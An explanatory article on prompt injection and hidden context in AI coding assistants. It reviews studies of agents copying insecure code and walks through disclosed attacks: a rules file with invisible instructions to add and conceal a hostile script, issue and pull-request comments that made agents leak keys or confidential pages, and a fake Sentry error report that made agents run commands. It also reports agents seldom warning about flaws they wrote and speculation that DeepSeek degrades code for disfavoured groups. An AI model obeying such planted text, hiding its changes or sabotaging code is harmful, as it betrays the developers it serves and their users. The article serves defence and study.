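# Prompt injection and hidden context in AI-generated code

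## How a coding assistant builds its context and what prompt injection is

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to suggest or write code for a software developer. Simple versions complete the line or function under the cursor. Coding agents can also read files, run commands and change a project over many steps. Both work from a *context*, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. The developer's request is only part of the context, which also includes the vendor's instructions, the project's existing files, documentation, web pages and the output of other programs.

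Prompt injection is text in the context that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. In a coding assistant, it can cause the model to write code with a security flaw or an agent to run a command nobody asked for. This can happen largely because of how these products put a request together.

### From keyboard to code

Suppose a developer writes the first line of a function and asks the assistant to "finish this function". The model remembers nothing about the project. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) explains that language models are stateless, so the product must rebuild the relevant information and resend it with every request.

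GitHub Copilot assembles a fairly modest context for its suggestions in the editor. According to Salva, in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, it can build a prompt from the contents of the current file, neighbouring or related files, file paths and the repository's address. A proxy server screens the prompt for abusive language and attempts to trick the model, then passes it on. An earlier post from GitHub (2023) describes a technique called "neighboring tabs", which widened the source material from the current file to every file open in the editor. A file left open for an unrelated reason can therefore affect the suggestion.

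A coding agent assembles much more context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent, does this. Codex sends the model general instructions on how to behave (usually called the *system prompt*), a list of tools that the model may call, and a list of input messages. The input starts with a description of the sandbox, the restricted area in which shell commands run. Any instructions from the developer's configuration file come next, followed by "user instructions" that Codex gathers from several places, and then the working directory and the type of shell. The developer's three-word message comes last.

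Some of the tools come from outside the product. Many assistants connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a separate program offer an assistant tools and data. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that eight supported MCP. Each tool's description is included in the prompt as text.

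The developer may also be unaware of the rules files, which are project files of standing instructions that an assistant loads automatically. InfoQ's (2026) account of Bolin's post lists one of them, AGENTS.md, among Codex's inputs. Barbaste and colleagues describe how Codex joins together every AGENTS.md from the project's root folder down to the working folder, while Copilot, according to GitHub's documentation, gives precedence to the nearest one. Two other agents, Mistral Vibe and OpenCode, load more rules files during a task, when the model reads something in a folder those files govern. Rules files change how agents behave. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared agents with and without them and found that agents followed the instructions well, running more tests and searching and reading more files.

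The model then produces its first output, which is often a request to use a tool, such as a search for other places where the function's name occurs. The agent runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a closing message instead of a tool request. The eleven agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues retrieve code using text search, file-name patterns and similar mechanical methods, not by comparing meanings. A search for a name can therefore bring in any file that contains it, including tests, copied libraries and files that mention it in stale comments.

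The prompt grows with each round. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a comment that the agent read in its second step is still there in its twentieth, unless Codex has compacted the conversation to save space. Ark, a small teaching agent that Valente built, resends the system prompt, the task and AGENTS.md every time but keeps the detailed history of only the four latest steps.

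An editor assistant finishes by showing a suggestion, whereas an agent changes files and can do so with nobody at the keyboard. Automated build systems, which test and package a project whenever someone changes it, can start a coding agent as one of their steps. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) describes Copilot coding agent as an "autonomous background agent".

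### The parts of the context and who wrote them

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, compress all this into one line:

*Y* = *A*(*s*, *q*, *r*, *C*)

*Y* is the generated code and *A* is the coding agent. The agent's inputs are the system prompt *s*, the user's prompt *q*, the rules file *r* and a collection *C* of other context, such as source files and documentation. *C* may be empty, for instance when the developer wants a standalone script. A developer can type the same *q* on two days and get different code because *r* or *C* has changed. The formula shows the agent's loop as a single step, but in practice *C* grows as the task proceeds, and the model's choices about what to open partly determine what *C* contains.

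Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, divide the context by author instead. Their region *D* holds what the developer wrote: the prompt, instructions and code. Region *U* is untrusted and holds imported files, pasted snippets, retrieved examples, code from dependencies (outside packages that the project uses), and the output of other tools or models. The trust boundary, the point where material from a less trusted source enters a more trusted system, lies between *D* and *U*, and outside content crosses it on entering the context. Side by side, the two schemes look roughly like this:

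| Part of the context | Symbol | Who usually wrote it | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | *s* | The assistant's vendor | Outside the scheme |
| Typed request | *q* | The developer | *D* |
| Rules file | *r* | The developer, a colleague, or a stranger who published it | *D* or *U* |
| The developer's own code | *C* | The developer | *D* |
| Imported files, snippets, dependency code | *C* | Other people | *U* |
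| Search results, web pages, program output | *C* | Whoever wrote the material that the tool returned | Mostly *U* |

The rules file is hard to classify. Wang and colleagues point out that developers commonly download ready-made ones from public repositories and marketplaces. A downloaded file that nobody has read belongs in *U*, even though the assistant loads it as guidance. Source files in any shared project are also hard to classify, because one file may contain lines from the developer and a dozen other contributors.

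Untrusted context and hidden context overlap but are different. Hidden context is any context that the developer did not write for the request and does not see or review. A vendor's system prompt is usually hidden, but the developer has chosen to rely on the vendor. A forum answer is untrusted because a stranger wrote it, even if the developer read it closely before pasting it.

### One stream of text

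Munir and colleagues propose a security property called provenance-aware instruction handling, where provenance means the record of who wrote a piece of text and how it arrived. Under this property, the assistant may follow directives in *D* but should treat everything in *U* as material to reason about, including sentences phrased as commands.

The obstacle appears in their expression for how the model generates code, π(· | *D* ∪ *U*), where π is the model's probability distribution over possible completions, given the context. The union (∪) does not record which elements came from which set. Unless something outside the model distinguishes the two sources, a directive in an imported file has the same standing as one the developer typed.

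Software converts the whole prompt into tokens, integers that stand for words and pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from the ones before it. The developer's request and a comment in a library become numbers in the same sequence. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026), an experiment on repairing reported bugs, uses a prompt template that opens with a sentence setting the task, leaves a slot for the bug report and another for the code, and closes with rules on how to format the answer. The text of the bug report therefore sits between two passages of genuine instructions.

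Commercial products do label the pieces of the context. In Codex, every input message has one of four roles, in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Models learn in training to give higher-priority roles more weight, but no separate mechanism checks that they do. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer where text came from more by how it sounds than by its label.

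The labels can also be coarse. Codex sends its "user instructions" under the same role as the typed request. Gemini CLI and Pi, two other agents in the corpus of Barbaste and colleagues, put the project's rules file in the system prompt itself. Mistral Vibe adds a log of recent changes to its system prompt, so a contributor's description of a change can appear alongside the vendor's own instructions. The same prompt ranks seven levels of authority, with external data at the bottom, to be read as data. That ranking is sensible, but it is also text in the stream, and it works only if the model follows it.

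A vendor also could not train the model to obey only the typed request, because rules files exist to give the model instructions. Ark's system prompt includes an explicit instruction to follow them as local guidance. The assistant therefore has to follow instructions in some of the text that the developer did not type and ignore commands in the rest.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is older than coding agents. The phrase appeared on Twitter in May 2022, and in the same month the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection". The term "prompt injection" became common after the programmer Simon Willison proposed it that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which discussed demonstrations by Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked the language model GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to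 ignore the task and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

In this original form, called *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types into the application and targets whoever built it. *Indirect* prompt injection arrives through material the model reads, such as a file or web page. Kai Greshake and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*, with attacks on real applications. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV, and the recruiter's screening software treats that sentence as an instruction to approve the candidate. The indirect form matters most for coding assistants because the person at the keyboard is normally the victim.

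### SQL injection, jailbreaking and poisoned training data

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a flaw in programs that query databases. A vulnerable program builds its query by joining strings, one of which is a visitor's username. A visitor who enters a fragment of SQL, the query language, instead of a name can make the database run it, and so read or delete whole tables. The well-known fix is a parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command with a placeholder and passes the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as a command.

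Willison hoped for something similar from language models, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields and was still vulnerable through the data field. Separate fields are not enough because their contents can be combined before they reach the model. Codex requests, for example, keep instructions, tools and input apart, but OpenAI's server then assembles them into a single prompt. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the then-current architecture.

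David C considers the analogy dangerous because it encourages engineers to expect a similar fix. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently by design, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions uses them on behalf of someone who has none. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. This is a judgement about present designs, and he offers no proof, but it fits what has happened since 2022.

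People also confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, a complaint Willison (2024) makes in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Jailbreaking tries to get past a model's built-in safety filters to make it produce something its maker has forbidden. By Willison's definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. Some attacks are both. Munir and colleagues explain why the difference matters in practice for generated code. Models learn to refuse the openly disallowed content that a jailbreak asks for, but an insecure function looks like ordinary code and contains little that would trigger a refusal.

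To poison training data, an attacker must get examples into the material a model learns from. These examples change the model's parameters, so they can affect any later user whose work matches the trigger. Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged and only requires placing text in one developer's context. Removing that text keeps it out of later requests, but any code the model has already written stays in the project.

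### Altered code and altered actions

Prompt injection in a coding assistant can lead to *altered code* or *altered actions*. Code is altered when the assistant does the job but also does something the attacker wanted, such as leaving out a security check or, in the case that Wang and colleagues study, using an attacker's package in place of a well-known one. Actions are altered when an agent runs a command, sends a file somewhere or changes a setting without authority.

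Researchers usually describe the weaknesses in altered code by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. For example, an assistant under prompt injection may well write a program that is open to SQL injection, which is CWE-89.

An altered action happens at once, with whatever permissions the agent holds, and a control on tool use may block it. Altered code violates no permission, because the developer asked the agent to write code. It stays in the project as what Munir and colleagues call a "durable weakness" until somebody runs the program or attacks it, perhaps long after the text that caused it has left the context. An agent that runs its own code can turn altered code into an altered action within the same task, for example by writing an import of a malicious package and then installing that package to test the function.

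## How existing code and incidental wording affect the security of new code

Coding assistants write insecure code even when nobody has tampered with their context. How often they do so depends partly on the code already in the project, and possibly on details of the request unrelated to the task. Any measurement of what an attacker's text adds must account for these effects, because some of the flaws would have appeared without it.

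### How often agents write secure code unprompted

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, started from 150 real vulnerabilities and turned each into three tasks. The agent has to fill in the function that contained the flaw, rewrite the whole file, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The 450 tasks cover seven programming languages. Each specification describes what the code should do without mentioning security. One set of tests, hidden from the agent, checks that the code works, and another hidden set attacks the running program to see whether the old vulnerability is back.

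The six agents in the study passed the functional tests in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The agent running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1% of tasks. The other five had rates of 16.4% to 24.7%. Each agent secured all three versions of a task for at most about 12% of the vulnerabilities.

In one of these failures, the model Kimi-K3 was asked to rebuild a Java file that imports archives of settings. It wrote 207 lines, compiled the project, wrote its own tests and fixed a bug that they exposed. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests, and a developer who tried the import feature would have seen nothing wrong. But it failed all four security tests because it used a parser's default settings, which let an uploaded file choose which Java classes the program instantiates.

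Every task is set where human developers once made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases, so the 25.1% is not an estimate of how much everyday AI-written code is secure. Results also varied with the type of weakness. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts succeeded on memory-safety tasks, where the defence is often a simple check on a length or a pointer, but only 0.7% succeeded on tasks where the code had to withhold information that the specification did not mark as sensitive.

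Every agent did at least as well on security when rebuilding a source tree as when filling in a function, even though rebuilding requires more code. Context may partly explain this. Wu and colleagues suggest that filling a gap in existing code encourages an agent to reproduce the flawed original, whereas an agent that starts afresh chooses its own checks. This is plausible, but their comparison cannot establish it, because the amount of code and the detail of the specification also differ between the two tasks.

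### The same task with secure and insecure code nearby

Showing that context is the cause requires changing only the surrounding material while holding the task, agent and instructions fixed. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) did this in two settings.

In one setting, agents wrote the server side (backend) of web applications. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each written in four programming frameworks. The new application went into a folder with up to five finished applications that it did not depend on. The researchers built a secure and an insecure version of each finished application and checked that both worked. They also ran every task with no neighbouring applications.

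The other setting used 20 pairs of tasks in five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw, such as a missing check on data length, and asked the agent to fill the gap from a short description. The two tasks in each pair differed only in the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers did not run the tasks without related code, since the tasks depend on the rest of the project.

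Their measure is the share of implementations that are both correct and secure:

passˢᵉᶜ(*R*) = average of [ pass(*y*) × sec₁(*y*) × sec₂(*y*) × … ]

Here *y* is one implementation that the agent writes in the repository *R*. pass(*y*) is 1 if the code works and 0 if it does not. Each sec term covers one type of vulnerability and is 0 if the tests find it and 1 otherwise, so a single failure of any kind makes the product 0. The average runs over all tasks and repeated attempts. The gap between contexts is passˢᵉᶜ(*R*⁺) − passˢᵉᶜ(*R*⁻), where *R*⁺ is the repository with secure related code and *R*⁻ is the one with insecure related code.

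Sun and colleagues report differences in percentage points but label them with a percent sign. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.0% with secure C/C++ context to 42.0% with insecure context, which they report as a decline of 49.0%. In relative terms, it fell by more than half.

The backend results, in percentage points, were as follows. Each agent made 288 attempts per condition.

| Agent | Insecure neighbours compared with none | Secure neighbours compared with none | Gap between secure and insecure |
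|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

In the C/C++ projects, where the researchers also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the gap ranged from 25.0 to 49.0 points and averaged 35.4.

The 3.4 in the paper's abstract comes from comparing insecure neighbours with no neighbours, while the 35.4 beside it comes from comparing insecure with secure context. The backend figure comparable to 35.4 is 7.8 rather than 3.4.

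I would not lean hard on the 3.4.

For Claude Opus 5, the loss is six of 288 implementations, although results for all three agents moved in the same direction. The C/C++ effect is far too large to dismiss as a difference of a few implementations, but it has other limits. Code counts as "correct" there if the project builds, and the security test is a single input known to trigger the old flaw. The researchers also chose places with a close counterpart elsewhere in the project, which only 253 of 804 candidates had. The 35.4-point effect therefore applies to code with such a counterpart, not to C code in general.

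In one run in OpenSC, a smart-card project, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up the flaw from a neighbouring file it had opened, which did a similar job. The agent's code checked the length of a file path before using it when that file did, but left out the check when the researchers had removed it from the file.

Agents mostly copied weaknesses that were relevant to the task. When the neighbouring applications were insecure only in ways that could not apply to the new one, the results changed little and in no consistent direction, so insecure surroundings did not make the agents' code less secure in general. Memory of these public projects cannot explain the gap between the two versions of a task, because an agent could remember the original code equally well in both.

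### What instructions change

Sun and colleagues then asked agents to follow the existing structure and style, a request that would look normal in a rules file. This strengthened the effect of the surrounding code. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure backend neighbours rose from 4.5 to 9.0 points, and secure neighbours also helped more. In the C/C++ projects, the gap widened for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points.

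A warning to be careful with existing code and not to bring in its bugs narrowed the C/C++ gap for every agent. In the backend tasks, the warning brought Claude Opus 5 back to its score without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours, compared with the instruction to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code, good and bad, but developers want them to tell the two apart.

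A general reminder to follow security best practices raised scores in both settings but did not eliminate the effect of context. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt with secure C/C++ context and in 68.0% of attempts with insecure context. Across all five agents, the gap between secure and insecure context was still 11 to 32 points with either the warning or the reminder.

Wu and colleagues also tested adding a one-sentence security reminder to all 450 of their tasks. The share of code that was both working and secure rose by between 15.6 and 21.5 percentage points for three of the four agents, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 46.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. The reminder is clearly worth adding because it takes no effort, but more than half of the tasks still did not produce working, secure code.

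### What agents wrote about their own vulnerable code

The agents could often identify the flaws they had just written. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable C/C++ implementations by GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and continued each conversation in two separate ways, once asking the agent to review its code for bugs and once asking why it had written the code that way.

On average, the agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of reviews. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate, at 75.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest, at 64.2%. In 76.5% of explanations, they cited another place in the project that contained a similar vulnerability. They seldom volunteered a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in the closing message of 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

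The 76.5% would be weak evidence alone, because a model's later explanation is not a record of how it produced the code. But the figure is consistent with the experiment, in which changing the neighbouring code changed the result. The reviews suggest that missing knowledge is not the main problem in these tasks, which supports checking finished code as a separate step.

### Code that developers have commented out

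Code that no longer runs can still affect an AI assistant's suggestions. Developers often disable code by turning it into a comment. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found such code in 84.62% of 6,403 popular Python repositories. CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, flagged defects in 21.19% of the commented-out lines they could scan.

The researchers collected 1,000 Python files with a known defect and cut out the defective lines. They asked GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor to fill the gap, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In some runs they added nothing to the file, and in others they put the missing lines back as a comment, up to eight lines above the gap or three below it. A further set of runs used a harmless commented-out passage of the same length.

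The defective comment raised the number of defects in every combination of tool, model and position. The average relative increase was between 20.69% and 25.07%, depending on the tool and model. The largest was 58.17%, from 416 defective results per 1,000 to 658, or about 24 percentage points. Harmless comments always led to fewer defects than defective ones, so the increase was due to the comments' content and not just their presence.

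This design isolates context as the cause, but it tests a strong form of context, because the comment contains the same lines that originally filled the gap. Only 207 of the 1,000 samples were security vulnerabilities, while 340 were maintainability defects. The models date from 2024, so the newer agents in the study by Sun and colleagues are better evidence about current products, though that study did not test comments.

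The tools did more than copy the comment, since defects still rose when Huang and colleagues deleted its second half or put a tag around it that labelled it as vulnerable. The effect depended on the tool as well as the model. In Copilot, a comment below the gap raised defects by at least 43%, whereas one above it typically raised them by about 10%. Cursor showed no such pattern with the same two models. Huang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how Copilot presents the text after the cursor to the model.

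They also told the tools not to refer to the commented-out code. This cut defects by 4.93% to 21.84%, which they consider inadequate. That range slightly understates the instruction's effect, since many of the defects would have occurred without the commented-out code. For GPT-4o in Cursor, defects fell from 499 to 390, below the 426 it produced without the commented-out code. In the other three combinations of model and tool, the instruction eliminated between roughly a quarter and a little over half of the defects that the commented-out code had added.

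### Edits that the developer has undone

Some editors now suggest a developer's next change unprompted, by sending the model a record of what the developer has recently viewed and edited. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, read the source code of two such products, GitHub Copilot and the Zed editor, and found that this record includes text the developer has deleted with the undo command. They also describe an incident in which a developer briefly opened a configuration file containing a secret key, and the editor later suggested the key as part of the code. The editor kept suggesting the key even after the developer had listed the file for exclusion.

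The researchers tested Zeta, the model behind Zed's suggestions, and then tested four products by hand. In one scenario, the edit history contained a database query built by joining strings, which exposes code to SQL injection, while the code around the cursor used safe parameterised queries. Zeta suggested the unsafe form in 33% of runs. Cursor did so in eight of ten cases, Copilot and Trae in seven each, and Zed in none, although Zed uses Zeta. Ten cases per product is a small sample, so the products' exact rates deserve little weight.

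In another scenario, a developer typed a password into the code and immediately undid the edit. Zeta suggested restoring the password in every run, and the four products did so in 90% of cases on average.

Lyu and colleagues did not run the same scenarios with a clean history, so most of their rates do not show that context was the cause. Some of the unsafe queries might have appeared anyway. When the researchers gave Zeta no insecure example and let it choose an encryption or hashing method, it chose a weak one in 90% of runs. The undone password is stronger evidence of context's effect, because a model is very unlikely to produce the same password by chance.

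### Politically sensitive words in requests to DeepSeek

All these studies concern code that is at least somewhat relevant to the task. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tests whether irrelevant words can also affect security. The experiment used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and stated in the system prompt whom the code was for. They made 121 versions of this prompt by combining phrases such as "for a financial institution" with others such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement banned in China. They ran every task five times with each version, or 30,250 requests in total. Another language model scored the security of the answers, and its classification of code as vulnerable or not matched a human's in 91% of 85 sampled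 cases.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

Only the description of the customer changes, so the design could isolate the wording as the cause, but the published numbers are much less conclusive. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out particularly bad results, because it gives the rate for one very specific scenario and omits the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other uses in Tibet. Each version of the prompt has 250 answers, from 50 tasks run five times, so the rise is from about 48 vulnerable answers to 68. Among 121 versions, a few differences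 of that size could arise by chance, which supports his concern. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but it does not publish the tests.

The phrase "industrial control system" may also account for part of the rise. Earlier figures from the same company, published in a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, put the rate for industrial control systems at 22.8%. If both sets of figures come from the same runs, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points. The difference was much larger in the earlier report when the Islamic State was to run the system, with 42.1% of answers unsafe. However, DeepSeek refused 61% of requests for that group, and people outside China would also call it a sensitive subject.

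The Post's report lists three possible explanations: deliberate sabotage under government direction, poorer training data about certain regions, and the model inferring by itself that a disfavoured group should get worse code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow matter worsens a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Training the model to follow the Communist Party's line might have linked certain names with negative behaviour in general. A commenter on Slashdot suggests that any irrelevant detail may distract the model. CrowdStrike could test this with its own data, which includes neutral phrases such as "based in the USA", but it has not published the rates for them.

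An independent attempt to reproduce the effect, by gersonkroiz, a user of the forum LessWrong, found no noticeable difference between two of the prominent trigger phrases and a control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public set of coding tests. The test used static analysis, which looks for known patterns in code without running it and can easily miss an absent login check, one of the flaws CrowdStrike describes. gersonkroiz notes that the original post omits many details of the design and that the replicators had no security background. The effect may be real, but the public evidence for it is far weaker than the evidence that agents copy flaws from neighbouring code.

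## The inputs that outsiders can write

The experiments on neighbouring code involved no attacker, but the same sensitivity to context becomes a security problem when someone outside the project can choose part of what the assistant reads. What an attacker can do depends on when the assistant loads the text, whether anyone looks at it first and how long it stays in use.

The table below compares the main channels. An *issue* is a bug report or request filed on a project's website, and a *pull request* is a proposed change that other people can review and discuss. A *skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

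| Channel | Who can write it | When the assistant loads it | Does a person normally see it? | How long it has influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules files | Contributors, and strangers who publish ready-made ones | Automatically, usually at the start of a session | Seldom, once it is in the project | Every session until someone removes it |
| Source comments and READMEs | Contributors, and authors of copied or imported code | When the agent opens the file or a search finds it | Sometimes, but seldom in imported code | Every task that touches the file |
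| Issues and pull requests | On many public projects, anyone with an account | When a developer asks for a fix or review, or automatically on arrival | Usually, apart from parts the website does not display | Usually one task |
| Documentation and web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | When the agent looks something up | Seldom | Usually one task, but the page can change at any time |
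| Error reports and program output | Package authors, and sometimes anyone who can send a report | When the agent runs a program or looks up an error | Sometimes, in passing | Usually one task |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool's server | With every request while the tool is connected | Seldom | Until someone disconnects the tool |
| Plugins and skills | Whoever publishes them | After installation, when a task calls for them | At installation, if at all | Until someone uninstalls them |

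The last column covers only the text's effect on the assistant, since code already written stays in the project.

Some of this text is hidden. Certain characters are invisible on screen, and formatted documents can contain comments that don't appear on the rendered page. A model that receives the raw text receives both. But an attacker may not need to hide anything, because visible text works just as well if nobody reads it before the agent does.

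### Rules files and the Pillar Security disclosure

A rules file is probably the most useful of these channels to an attacker, because its instructions apply in every session. In March 2025, Pillar Security demonstrated an attack through this channel. Karliner (2025) calls the technique the "Rules File Backdoor" in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*.

Pillar's researchers wrote a rules file for Cursor that looked like ordinary advice on writing HTML but also contained hidden text in invisible characters. When they asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, it wrote one that loaded a script from a website the attacker controlled. This would let the attacker run code in the browser of anyone who visited the page. The hidden text included an instruction not to mention the script, and the agent's reply to the developer left it out. SC Media reported that Copilot also added the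 script without mentioning it.

A poisoned rules file affects everyone who uses an assistant on the project, and people who copy the project usually copy the file with it. Karliner names developer forums, project templates and pull requests to popular projects as likely ways for such files to enter a project. Pillar found that GitHub's page for reviewing proposed changes did not display the invisible characters, so the maintainer of a public collection of rules files could read a poisoned one carefully and still approve it.

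The demonstration shows convincingly what can happen, but not how often. Karliner reports no success rate, and both products have changed a great deal since. He also lists effects he did not test, such as weak encryption, incomplete login checks and code that leaks passwords. A developer who read the finished page would have seen the script, which was ordinary text, although Karliner describes the attack as virtually invisible. Checking the output this way is easy for a short web page but much harder when an agent has changed forty files.

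Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it maintained this position two days later, after Pillar had sent more detail. GitHub received a report on 12 March and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. This is a fair answer about the generated page, which users can inspect, but a poor one about the rules file, because GitHub's own website showed reviewers that file without the hidden part.

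Since 1 May 2025, github.com has displayed a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text (Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every character). The warning helps people who view the file there, but it does not stop an assistant from reading the hidden text, and a developer who copies the file from a forum does not see the warning.

### Source files, READMEs and project settings

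An agent opens source files and READMEs as its task requires, so a sentence planted in one may go unread by any agent for a long time. Anyone whose code ends up in the project can plant one. This includes people who write third-party packages, and few developers read the source code of those packages.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects known flaws of this kind from the CVE list, a public register of vulnerabilities. In GitHub Copilot, text hidden in a source file could lead the agent to change the editor's settings and then run the attacker's commands without the developer's approval (CVE-2025-62222). In the editor Windsurf, a file's name could carry an instruction because the product added file names to the prompt (CVE-2025-36730).

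The list mixes two different problems. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a poisoned configuration file could run code before the developer had typed anything or seen the dialog that asks whether to trust the project (CVE-2025-65099). Liu and colleagues present this as a case of the same threat, but code that runs before anyone has sent a request doesn't require the model to have read the file. The flaw looks more like a conventional one in how the product handles settings, which a vendor can repair completely. With the Copilot flaw, a vendor can protect the settings file, but the model may still follow the next planted sentence it reads.

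### Issues and pull requests

Many public projects accept issues and comments from strangers, and coding agents routinely read them. A developer may ask an agent to fix issue 412 or review a pull request. Some projects run agents automatically whenever an issue or pull request arrives, on build systems that hold access keys for publishing the software.

The researcher Aonan Guan showed that a stranger's text could make such agents reveal those keys. According to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, the attack worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, through pull request titles, issue text and the comments below them. The agent could return the stolen keys in a comment or a change to the code, so the attacker didn't need a server. Guan calls the technique "Comment and Control".

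The Azure DevOps case involved hidden text. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects, and Microsoft's official MCP server connects coding assistants to it. Manifold Security published the flaw on 21 July 2026, according to *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security company Secure.com. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) explains that the attacker put an instruction in a pull request's description, inside a comment that the website does not display. A reviewer who opened the page saw a normal description. When the reviewer asked an assistant to examine the change, the MCP server fetched the raw description and passed it to the assistant, including the hidden comment.

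The agent then used a pipeline (an automated build process) in another project, which the attacker had no permission to access. It retrieved confidential wiki pages from that project and posted them as a comment on the attacker's pull request. Every step used the reviewer's permissions, so the activity looked authorised. The attacker needed access to one Azure DevOps project to begin with, so the danger comes mostly from contractors or colleagues with limited access rather than strangers.

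Microsoft had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model distinguish it from instructions. The server applied it to wiki pages and pipeline results but not to pull request descriptions. Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the report, and Underhill mentions no fix. Extending spotlighting to these descriptions would close an obvious gap, though the researchers say it makes such attacks harder without ruling them out.

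The text in Guan's attack was visible to anyone, but reviewers could not have seen Manifold's on the web page. A tool that reveals hidden characters and comments would have helped in the Azure DevOps case, but it would not have protected an agent that starts work automatically when a comment appears.

### Documentation, web pages and messages

Agents look things up on the web, and developers ask them to read documentation for unfamiliar libraries. The owner of a page can put anything on it and change it later, so a page that was harmless when the developer checked it may be harmful when the agent reads it. On wikis and forums, anyone who can post can also write text that the agent may read.

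In versions of Cursor before 2.0, hidden instructions on a visited website could make the assistant run commands without the developer's approval (CVE-2026-31854). Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in which an unread message could take over an assistant that a developer had asked to summarise an inbox or a public Slack channel. The sender does not need to know anything about the project's code.

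### Error reports and program output

Developers often use agents to fix errors. An agent runs a program, reads the error message, tries a fix and runs the program again. Two disclosures from June 2026 describe attacks that exploit this process.

Tenet Security, another security company, calls its version "agentjacking". It involves Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in the code they send to every visitor so that browsers can report crashes, but anyone can send a report with that key. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a fake report in which the attacker's command appeared as advice on resolving the error. When a developer asked an agent to look into the errors on Sentry, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command on the developer's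 machine. The attacker could then obtain access keys, passwords for code repositories and the addresses of private projects.

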